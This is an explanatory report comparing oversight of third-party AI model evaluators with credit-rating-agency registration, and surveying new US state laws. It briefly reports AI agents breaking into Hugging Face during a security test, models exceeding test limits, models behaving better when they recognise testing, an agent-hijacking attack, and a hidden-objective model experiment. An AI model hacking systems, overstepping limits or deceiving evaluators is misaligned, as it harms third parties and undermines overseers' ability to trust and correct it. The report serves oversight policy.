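# Accreditation and licensing of third-party AI model evaluators

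## What AI evaluators and credit rating agencies do

An external evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models built by a separate company, the developer, or reviews how the developer manages the models' risks, and reports what it finds. Evaluators mostly assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Most evaluators are small and only a few years old. They have so far worked without a licence from any public authority, on terms that each one negotiates with the developer it will assess. Credit rating agencies do a comparable job in finance. They publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually chooses and pays them. After their ratings of mortgage securities failed in 2007 and 2008, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union put the agencies under much stricter rules. Those rules could be adapted to AI evaluators,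 but how well they would fit depends on how alike the two trades are.

### An evaluation from contract to report

In November 2026 Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them, agreed to assess OpenAI from inside the company. Much of the agreement is public, which is unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators normally work under custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes.

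Apollo's contract places a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and specifies four claims for them to test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the claims, which are that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

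OpenAI is to give Apollo released and unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), training data, earlier test results, records of behaviour that its monitors flagged, and the computing power to run new tests. OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

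To test a model, researchers give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as hacking or helping with dangerous biology, while others look for bad conduct, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. When the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, the tester also has to build the set-up around it, which OpenAI calls the harness. OpenAI acknowledges that the harness can change how well a model uses tools or recovers from mistakes. Two competent evaluators can therefore get different results from the same model.

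In a safeguards review, the evaluator checks whether the developer's protections would hold if the model turned out to be dangerous. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, or may run monitors that watch its activity. Apollo's fourth claim belongs in this kind of review, since a model that works against its developers can do less damage if somebody notices in time.

Developers get to comment on an evaluation before it is published. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving them a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.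 If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on everything else, each listing the questions Apollo could not assess.

Most engagements so far have been much more limited. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early checkpoints and let them apply their own methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company said that testers of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, and the card may contain little about how the testers reached them.

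Evaluators commonly complain that they have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release in September 2026. SecureBio narrowed its plans and ultimately received four days. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio's shortfall is public only because AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose such shortfalls.

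### Who the evaluators are

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, and it had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in March 2024. By October 2026 it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, but its funding had grown much faster. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

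METR has also widened its work to company-wide assessments. In the spring of 2026 it assessed the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, under agreements that the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped to negotiate. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that repeating such an assessment periodically is a much more promising way to address the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes than testing a single model just before its release.

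Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for analysing what AI agents do. Commercial evaluators are more varied. Vals AI, a start-up that measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. The US government's AI Safety Institute selected Scale AI as its first independent evaluator in early 2025, and the company was to test developers' models with methods the two designed together, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

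Governments also evaluate models directly, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute do under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine settings, including aviation. It concludes that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, while private firms under public oversight could handle reviews of governance and security. The study describes who audits what in those industries but does not measure which arrangement works best.

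A developer can have leverage over an evaluator without paying it a fee. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no compensation for evaluating models, though companies give it access to the models and let it use them for free. METR has disclosed that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them. The leverage is more obvious when developers do pay fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that a small assessor can come to depend on regular contracts from a single company.

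### The pledges of late 2026

This was a specialist matter until July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a third outside researcher to examine what had happened. They had six days on site over three visits, and METR took no payment. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

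On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic soon announced that staff from Faculty would test its safeguards and its models' behaviour, and that it would pay for the work itself, though it said long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its tools to other companies. NPR found no mention of that relationship in either company's press release.

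At the end of the month the White House published a voluntary one-page accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The signatories agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

OpenAI gave its pledge a definite form on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo, it had signed three other assessors:

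- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. A broader look at the company's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
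- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, which makes it look more like a contractor than an auditor.

Researchers quickly objected. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, added that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessment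 teams. thezvi noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him and two colleagues in October. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but Korbak and one of the others believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators. Korbak called Altman's promise an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Four months with training records gives assessors much more access than SecureBio's four days did, but still far less than an employee has. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI states that it developed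 the protocols with the assessors' input and that each engagement begins with an agreed scope.

### What a credit rating is

A credit rating is a letter grade that expresses an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt on time. On S&P's scale, AAA is the safest grade and D means default. The borrower, or issuer, may be a company, a government or a legal vehicle that exists only to hold loans. It typically applies for a rating, gives the agency's analysts confidential information, and sees a draft in time to correct factual mistakes. A committee of analysts sets the grade, and the agency publishes it and revises it as circumstances change. An AI evaluation follows a similar sequence.

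Investors use ratings because they cannot study thousands of bonds themselves. Many pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, and in many countries regulators let banks and insurers keep less capital against highly rated debt. A downgrade can therefore raise an issuer's borrowing costs or force some holders to sell.

For most of their history, credit rating agencies charged the investors who read their ratings. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909 and sold the results to investors in printed manuals. In the early 1970s the main US agencies started charging issuers instead, a model known as issuer-pays. Economists usually give several reasons for the change and disagree about how much each mattered. Photocopiers made it easy to share a manual without paying for it. The collapse of the railroad company Penn Central in 1970 alarmed investors in short-term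 corporate debt, so sound borrowers became willing to pay to prove they were creditworthy. Financial regulations also referred to ratings more and more, so issuers could hardly do without them. Under issuer-pays, anyone could read a rating for free, but the agency's income came from the issuer it was rating.

The weakness showed in mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the pool in layers, with the top layer taking losses last, and the agencies rated most of the value of those top layers AAA. Their models relied on years of rising house prices and underestimated how many borrowers would default together if prices fell nationwide. When prices fell, the agencies downgraded thousands of securities, many of them rated AAA, and investors and banks that had relied on the ratings took heavy losses. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false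 sense of safety*, blames incentives, arguing that a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could switch to a more compliant competitor, and that penalties came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival. The effects of bad models and bad incentives are hard to separate, and researchers still dispute how much of the failure the payment arrangement caused.

### The two trades side by side

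| | Credit rating agency | External AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | Thousands of companies, governments and securities | A handful of developers, their models and their safety practices |
| Source of payment | Usually the issuer | Mixed: Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no fee but receives free access; taxpayers fund the government institutes |
| Users of the result | Investors, banks, financial regulators | The developer when it decides on a release; governments, customers and the public |
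| How errors come to light | Highly rated borrowers default, sometimes years later | An accident, a leak or a later test, if at all |

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to supervise evaluators. Because defaults can be counted, an agency that has graded thousands of bonds can compare the default rate in each grade with what the grade implied, and so can its critics. This check was too slow to prevent the losses of 2008, but it did eventually show who had been wrong. There is no similar check on an evaluator who reports that a model is unlikely to subvert its developers. If a year passes without incident, the finding may have been right, or the dangerous situation may never have arisen. The model may also change before a track record can build up. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A public authority would therefore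 have to judge evaluators largely by how they work, because their results will seldom show which of them are good.

AI evaluators also depend more than rating agencies on the cooperation of the companies they assess. An agency can rate a large company from its published accounts, and agencies sometimes do so without the company's consent. An outsider can test a released AI model, but can't examine an unreleased one, or the training data and monitoring records, unless the developer grants access. This gives the developer leverage that few issuers have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and the small number of clients makes this worse. An evaluator that offends OpenAI loses a large part of its market, while an agency that offends one industrial borrower has thousands of others. The agencies came closest to the evaluators'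 position in mortgage securities, where a few large investment banks brought much of the business.

Evaluation methods are also less mature than credit rating methods. Rating agencies have had more than a century of bond defaults to learn from, and still misjudged a new product. Evaluators have only a few years of experience, with systems that change constantly. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The tests can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits of the test during evaluations by two outside partners. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and regard the upper two as not yet feasible. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer, so today's evaluators have to trust developers to some extent. Their findings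 are still useful. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce counts evaluation results among the best evidence available on model safety.

### Forms of official approval

Proposals for overseeing evaluators often use the terms "licence", "registration" and "accreditation" loosely, but their legal effects differ a good deal. A licence is permission from a public authority to do work that is illegal without it, such as practising medicine. Registration is entry on an official list, such as California's new registry for AI auditors, and may require slight or demanding proof of competence. Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent to do a stated kind of work, as when a national accreditation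 body assesses a testing laboratory against an international standard. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors with several tiers.

Designation gives a qualified firm an official status but leaves others free to work without it. The independent verification organization (IVO), which Fathom promotes and several US states have taken up, fits this description best. Fathom speaks of licensing IVOs, but its plan lets developers choose whether to take part and does not forbid evaluators without the status from testing models. Personal certification goes to an individual who has passed a test of competence. Many investment analysts hold the Chartered Financial Analyst credential, for instance, but banks can still hire people without it.

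A scheme's official name does not reliably show what kind of scheme it is. The European Union "registers" credit rating agencies, but an agency established there may not publish ratings until it has registered, so registration works as a licence.

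## How rating agencies are registered

Both the United States and the EU register rating agencies, but only the EU requires registration. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, explain in SEC (2025) that an agency can issue ratings without registering, as long as it does not issue them as a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). US registration is therefore closer to a designation than a license. Agencies want it because some financial rules count only the ratings of NRSROs.

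### Recognition by staff letter, 1975 to 2006

The term NRSRO dates from 1975, when the SEC rewrote its rule on how much capital securities dealers must hold. Dealers could hold less capital against a bond with a high grade from an NRSRO, but the SEC did not define the term. Its staff treated Moody's, S&P and Fitch as NRSROs from the start. Any other agency had to ask for a no-action letter, in which the staff said they would not recommend action against a dealer who relied on that agency's ratings.

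The staff mainly asked whether users of ratings nationwide already considered the agency credible. New agencies had trouble meeting this test because investors had little reason to use ratings that did not count under the rules. Applicants had no form to complete, and the SEC had no deadline for a decision. By 2000 the staff had recognised only four more agencies, and mergers had absorbed all four, leaving the original three. Egan-Jones, a small agency that earns its fees mainly from investors, first asked for recognition in 1998 and was still waiting eight years later.

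The energy company Enron's collapse in December 2001 drew Congress's attention to rating agencies, because the three big agencies had rated its debt safe until days before its bankruptcy. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the staff letters with a formal procedure. The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) put that procedure into effect. ThinkAdvisor's *Rating Agencies Sign Up For NRSRO Status* (2007) lists the first seven agencies to register that September, including the big three, the insurance specialist A.M. Best and two Japanese firms. Egan-Jones followed in December.

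### Applying to the SEC

An applicant first chooses one or more of five classes of rating to apply for: financial institutions, insurance companies, other companies, asset-backed securities (claims on pools of loans) and government debt.

A credit rating agency applies to register with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by completing Form NRSRO. Under the U.S. Code, the applicant must supply statistics on how its past ratings performed over short, medium and long periods, and describe its methods, organisation, conflicts of interest and protections for confidential information. An applicant without a code of ethics must explain why. Once registered, the agency must publish most of this on its website. It gives the SEC a list of its 20 largest clients in confidence.

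The applicant also needs certifications from at least ten unaffiliated qualified institutional buyers, a legal category of large professional investors. Each must state that it has used the agency's ratings in a given class for the past three years, and every class needs at least two such investors. They don't have to certify that the ratings were good. Congress exempted agencies that already had a staff letter, so the established firms never had to collect certifications. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists one conditional exemption from part of the requirement, in August 2016, apparently for Morningstar's former rating agency.

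Once the application is complete, the SEC has 90 days to grant it or open proceedings on whether to refuse. Those proceedings must end within 120 days of the application, though the SEC can extend them by up to 90 days if it publishes its reasons, or for longer if the applicant consents. The SEC must register an applicant that meets the requirements unless it finds that the applicant lacks the money and management to produce ratings with integrity and follow its own methods, or that it has done something that would justify suspending or revoking a registration.

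Straightforward applications can move quickly. Demotech, which rates insurers, applied in April 2022 and received approval on 11 July, according to Carrier Management (2022). Pacific Credit Rating, a Latin American agency, completed its application in July 2025, and the SEC's *Order Granting Registration of Clasificadora de Riesgo Pacific Credit Rating S.A.C* (2026) followed almost six months later. Pacific had issued ratings in all three of its chosen classes since 1995 without NRSRO status. A firm with an established business elsewhere can easily show three years of use, but a start-up would struggle to survive that long on ratings that US rules do not recognize.

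The Egan-Jones case shows how the SEC handles a doubtful application. In 2013 the SEC revoked the firm's registration for asset-backed securities and government debt after finding that it had misstated its experience in those classes when applying. Egan-Jones kept its other three classes, and in January 2026 it completed a new application for the two it had lost. In the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), the commissioners questioned when the firm had begun rating in those classes, whether its investor certifications were valid, and whether its resources were adequate given past inspections. They set a deadline of 12 August for their decision and refused the application that day. Corso (2026), in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*, reports that the application contained inaccurate information about the firm's asset-backed business. Egan-Jones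 (2026) replied that it expected to address any concerns and that its existing registrations were unaffected.

After notice and a hearing, the SEC can also suspend a registration for up to a year or revoke it. The grounds include certain crimes, inadequate resources, failure to supervise staff who break securities law, and failure to file the yearly certification that the information on the form is still accurate.

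### Registering with the European Securities and Markets Authority

The EU passed its own law, Regulation 1060/2009, in September 2009. National regulators handled registration until the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took over in July 2011. An agency established in the EU applies to ESMA with details of its ownership, governance, finances, methods and conflict procedures, and the number, experience and pay arrangements of its analysts. It doesn't need certifications from investors. Agencies with fewer than 50 employees can ask for exemptions from some governance rules, such as the requirement for independent directors.

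ESMA has 20 working days to check that the application is complete, and another 45 to examine it and reach a fully reasoned decision. It can take 15 more days if, for instance, the agency plans to outsource work or endorse ratings made by an affiliate abroad. Registration is valid throughout the EU. ESMA can withdraw it from an agency that obtained it by false statements, no longer meets the conditions, or has issued no ratings for six months.

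Like the SEC, ESMA tracks which types of rating each agency is registered to provide. ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) lists them for each agency under five headings that nearly match the American classes. The regulation does not cover private ratings that an agency prepares for a single client who will not publish them. If legislators copied that exemption for AI evaluators, the rules would not cover reports that only the developer sees, even though those reports can inform a decision to release a model.

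### What the regulators may examine

US law forbids the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Article 23 of the EU regulation likewise bars ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methodologies. Such a ban makes sense because agencies rate governments, and officials who could dictate grades might protect their own country's debt. If a regulator prescribed one method, every agency would make the same mistakes. Investors might also mistake a state-approved method for a state guarantee. US law bars agencies from suggesting that the government has approved their abilities, and SEC staff state that registration "is not a Commission 'seal of approval.'"

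In practice, the SEC checks whether an agency does what it publicly says it does. It can act against an agency that issues ratings in material breach of its own published procedures, and it receives a yearly report on internal controls that the chief executive must attest to. For example, SEC staff examined ratings of securities backed by commercial property loans when many loans from 2013 and 2014 were coming due, interest rates were high and offices were half empty. They checked whether certain agencies had followed their own methods when issuing the ratings and reviewing them later, but did not assess whether the ratings were too generous.

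Checks of this kind can catch faults. When SEC staff examined the three big agencies in 2008, they found that analysts had adjusted the results of their mortgage models without recording why. But an agency can pass such checks while carefully following a bad method. The statute partly addresses this problem. The SEC may revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks adequate resources, and it must consider whether the agency's ratings in that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period. No agency is known to have lost its registration for a class because of inaccurate ratings.

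EU law sets a higher standard for rating methods. Article 8 requires them to be rigorous, systematic, continuous and open to validation against historical experience, including back-testing. Back-testing means comparing what a method would have predicted with what happened. ESMA can therefore object if an agency never compares its grades with defaults, but it can't tell the agency which model to use.

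The European version would be a better starting point for AI evaluators. They have no record of defaults to be judged by, so an authority that could not question the quality of their methods would have little left to assess. The authority could review those methods without interfering with the evaluators' conclusions, but it would need a substitute for the requirement to validate methods against historical data.

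### Entry barriers and market concentration

Critics said the old staff letters protected the big three from competition. Formal registration let more firms in. The SEC counted ten registered agencies at the end of 2024, and Pacific later became the eleventh. PRIA's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026), a summary of an SEC notice from June, gives the same number. In the EU, 19 agencies or groups of agencies have registered.

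The newcomers have won little business. S&P has 50.42% of the EU market, Moody's 29.63% and Fitch 11.82%, almost 92% in total, according to ESMA's latest figures, which use 2024 revenue. The other 16 agencies share the rest, and the largest of them, DBRS, has 1.99%. In the United States, Egan-Jones (2026) cites SEC staff figures showing that S&P has 50% of the 2.11 million outstanding ratings and Moody's 31.7%. With Fitch, the three have well above 90%. Egan-Jones, which competes with these firms and wanted the SEC to let it expand, argues that revenue would show even greater concentration because the big agencies charge more. An opinion article in Open Banker also objects to counting ratings, because an agency gets as much credit for rating every bond of one company as for rating the same number of bonds from many.

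ESMA's data suggest that the number of ratings an agency has issued can be a misleading measure of its market position. Scope, a German agency, has rated a third of the outstanding corporate securities in ESMA's sample and 40% of those from governments and public bodies, yet has only 1.23% of the revenue. Scope will have produced some of these ratings without being paid. DBRS is a stronger rival to the three leading agencies in structured finance, the business of packaging loans into securities, where it has rated almost a fifth of the instruments.

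The EU has tried to help smaller agencies since 2013. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider one with no more than 10% of the market. It can still choose only larger agencies, but must document that decision. ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) found that the top three had held over 90% of the market for years despite such efforts. Keogh reported in the *Financial Mirror* that Moody's and S&P together had just over 70% of the market on 2012 revenue. They now have 80%, but the two figures cover different markets because the United Kingdom has since left the EU.

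The EU ratings market is about as concentrated as the American one, even though ESMA has never required investors to vouch for an applicant, so the American certification rule is probably not the main cause of concentration. Investors know the big three agencies and can compare their ratings across thousands of bonds, and many funds name them in their investment rules. Decades of privileged status probably helped the big three build that position, but opening registration to other agencies did not undo it.

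### Ratings that the law requires

Registration matters more because regulations reward the use of ratings. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that agencies largely sell "regulatory licenses", meaning access to favourable treatment under financial rules. For example, if an insurer may hold less capital against a bond that an approved agency rates highly, it will accept a lower interest rate, and the issuer will gladly pay for the rating. Both gain even if the rating adds no new information. Only approved agencies can provide this benefit, so they lose few customers after a run of inaccurate ratings. Partnoy thought this explained why the agencies had prospered since the 1970s even though their ratings often lagged behind bond prices.

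The economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested part of the argument in 2010. DBRS had rated companies for years before the SEC recognised it in 2003, so they could compare bond yields before and after its ratings gained legal force. Yields moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. Borrowing costs fell by about 0.39 percentage points for companies that DBRS rated one notch higher than the other agencies did. SEC recognition may also have convinced some investors that DBRS was good at its job. But the effect was larger near the line between investment grade and speculative debt, where many rules apply, which favours Partnoy's explanation. Ratings still have some value apart from their legal force. Highly rated borrowers do default less often, and investors bought Moody's manuals for two decades before regulators began to refer to ratings in the 1930s.

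In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to remove the artificial demand for ratings. It deleted references to ratings from several statutes, and section 939A required every federal agency to replace such references in its own regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. The agencies largely complied, though slowly. Bank regulators turned to formulas and country risk scores from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The SEC took until the end of 2013 to drop ratings from the dealers' capital rule, where the term NRSRO had first appeared, and was still removing references from another rule in June 2023.

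Congress left state insurance regulation alone, and insurers still commonly use NRSRO ratings to work out how much capital they need. Many of these ratings are private, meaning the agency shows them only to the issuer or chosen investors. According to the SEC staff, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators, has found that small and medium agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. A press article in a consultation response on ESMA's website describes an NAIC study in which smaller agencies' private ratings were notably higher on average than those of the NAIC's own analysts. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the study statistically unsound. If the study is right, rules that reward high ratings can make new competitors more lenient.

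Other countries have done less than the United States to remove credit ratings from their rules. In 2013 the EU set a goal of deleting references to ratings from its financial law by 2020 if it could find alternatives, but its bank capital rules still use them. Morningstar DBRS reports that its ratings became eligible for use in Japanese insurers' capital assessments in April 2026. Private fund rules and bond indices also refer to ratings, and section 939A does not apply to them. A law that gave AI developers legal benefits for passing an approved evaluation would create the same kind of demand for certificates, whether or not the evaluations were any good.

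### What would carry over to AI evaluators

Approval by class of work would suit AI evaluators well. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes different skills from testing whether it deceives its operators, and reviewing a developer's governance takes different skills again. SecureBio could hold approval for biological testing alone. An authority could also withdraw approval for some classes and leave the others in place, as the SEC did with Egan-Jones in 2013. Congress wrote the five rating classes into statute in 2006. AI classes would need to be easier to change, because a kind of test that matters this year may be trivial or obsolete in two years.

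The requirement to disclose methods would also work for AI evaluators, provided they could withhold some material. If an evaluator publishes its test questions, developers may train their models on them, even by accident, and some questions about biology are dangerous in themselves. Form NRSRO already separates public from confidential information. An evaluator could publish how it designs and scores its tests and how much time and access it needs, and show the questions only to the authority. The confidential list of the 20 largest clients is also worth copying. Most evaluators would have few clients to list, and the authority would see if one developer supplied most of the income.

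Certification by experienced users would not work for AI evaluators, because few could find ten unaffiliated institutions that had relied on their findings for three years. The heaviest user of an evaluation is often the developer being assessed. Governments and business customers also read the results, but they seldom learn which ones were right.

An authority could instead test applicants directly by giving them a model with a deliberately planted fault. Anthropic researchers described an experiment of this kind in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal parameters or training data, failed.

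## Schemes for designating AI evaluation firms

American states enacted their first approval schemes for AI evaluators in 2026. The new state laws either give evaluators an official status or require developers to undergo an audit. Only the two federal proposals would do both, by requiring developers to hire a licensed evaluator, and Congress has passed neither.

### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency, which manages the state's technology and purchasing, will run both.

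The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028, and to work out by then how to suspend or end a designation. It sets no date by which an evaluator must apply or the agency must designate its first independent verification organization (IVO). By contrast, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that would-be IVOs must obtain designation by 2028.

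An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. When writing the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. The law leaves the standard of proof to the agency. Unlike an American credit rating agency, an applicant doesn't need past users to vouch for it, so a new firm could qualify.

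An IVO could lose its designation for ignoring appropriate standards, making false statements, having conflicts that impair its independence, keeping poor records or lapsing in cybersecurity. The agency must also consider any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Wrong findings alone are not grounds for losing designation, though repeated errors could cast such doubt. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance.

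Under SB 813, evaluators can work without being designated as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers don't have to hire one. Hiring an IVO gives a developer little protection in court, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

A much stronger early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. If one had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. By July 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission that would write safety standards, but legislators removed the commission before the final votes.

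AB 1405 is stricter on evaluators. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Earlier drafts set both dates in 2027. The registry will therefore work as a licence, like EU registration for rating agencies, but only for a narrow kind of work. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether OpenAI follows the safety framework it must publish under California law would probably have to register. SecureBio could probably keep testing models for biological capabilities without registering, unless a law required those tests.

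Registering requires little proof of competence. The auditor must list the California laws it audits under and any certifications it holds, describe its services in 500 words or fewer, and file an operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about its accuracy. AB 1405 does not require the agency to test any of this. Registered auditors have more demanding duties. They must follow conflict-of-interest rules, assign people who together have the necessary skills, list in each report what they could not assess, and keep their records for ten years.

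Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the violation. The state accountancy board investigates licensed accountants, who can follow their profession's rules instead of many of the new ones.

On 18 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must now publish the IVO requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029 because the governor can't change the statute.

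### Other American schemes

By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires audits of developers but creates no body to approve the auditors. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and describe its own methods and any conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and emergency managers can read the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

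As Kalkar and colleagues note, the auditors must be "competent" and financially independent of the developer, but the developer makes the first judgement on both points. Auditors don't need approval, so a bad auditor has none that could be revoked. The law also calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditors, unlike accountants, mostly lack these. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

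Connecticut's HB 5222, an omnibus bill passed in May 2026, includes a small pilot. The state can select up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that it sets. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This appears weaker than the presumption in California's early draft, but it still gives companies a legal reason to seek a pass. Credit ratings likewise became more valuable once financial rules rewarded them. The limit of five firms should at least make the pilot easy to supervise.

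Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, only directs a state technology commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let evaluators apply to the Attorney General for a licence. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were rigorous enough for the risks it chose to assess. It could lose the licence if its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026, when the current session ends.

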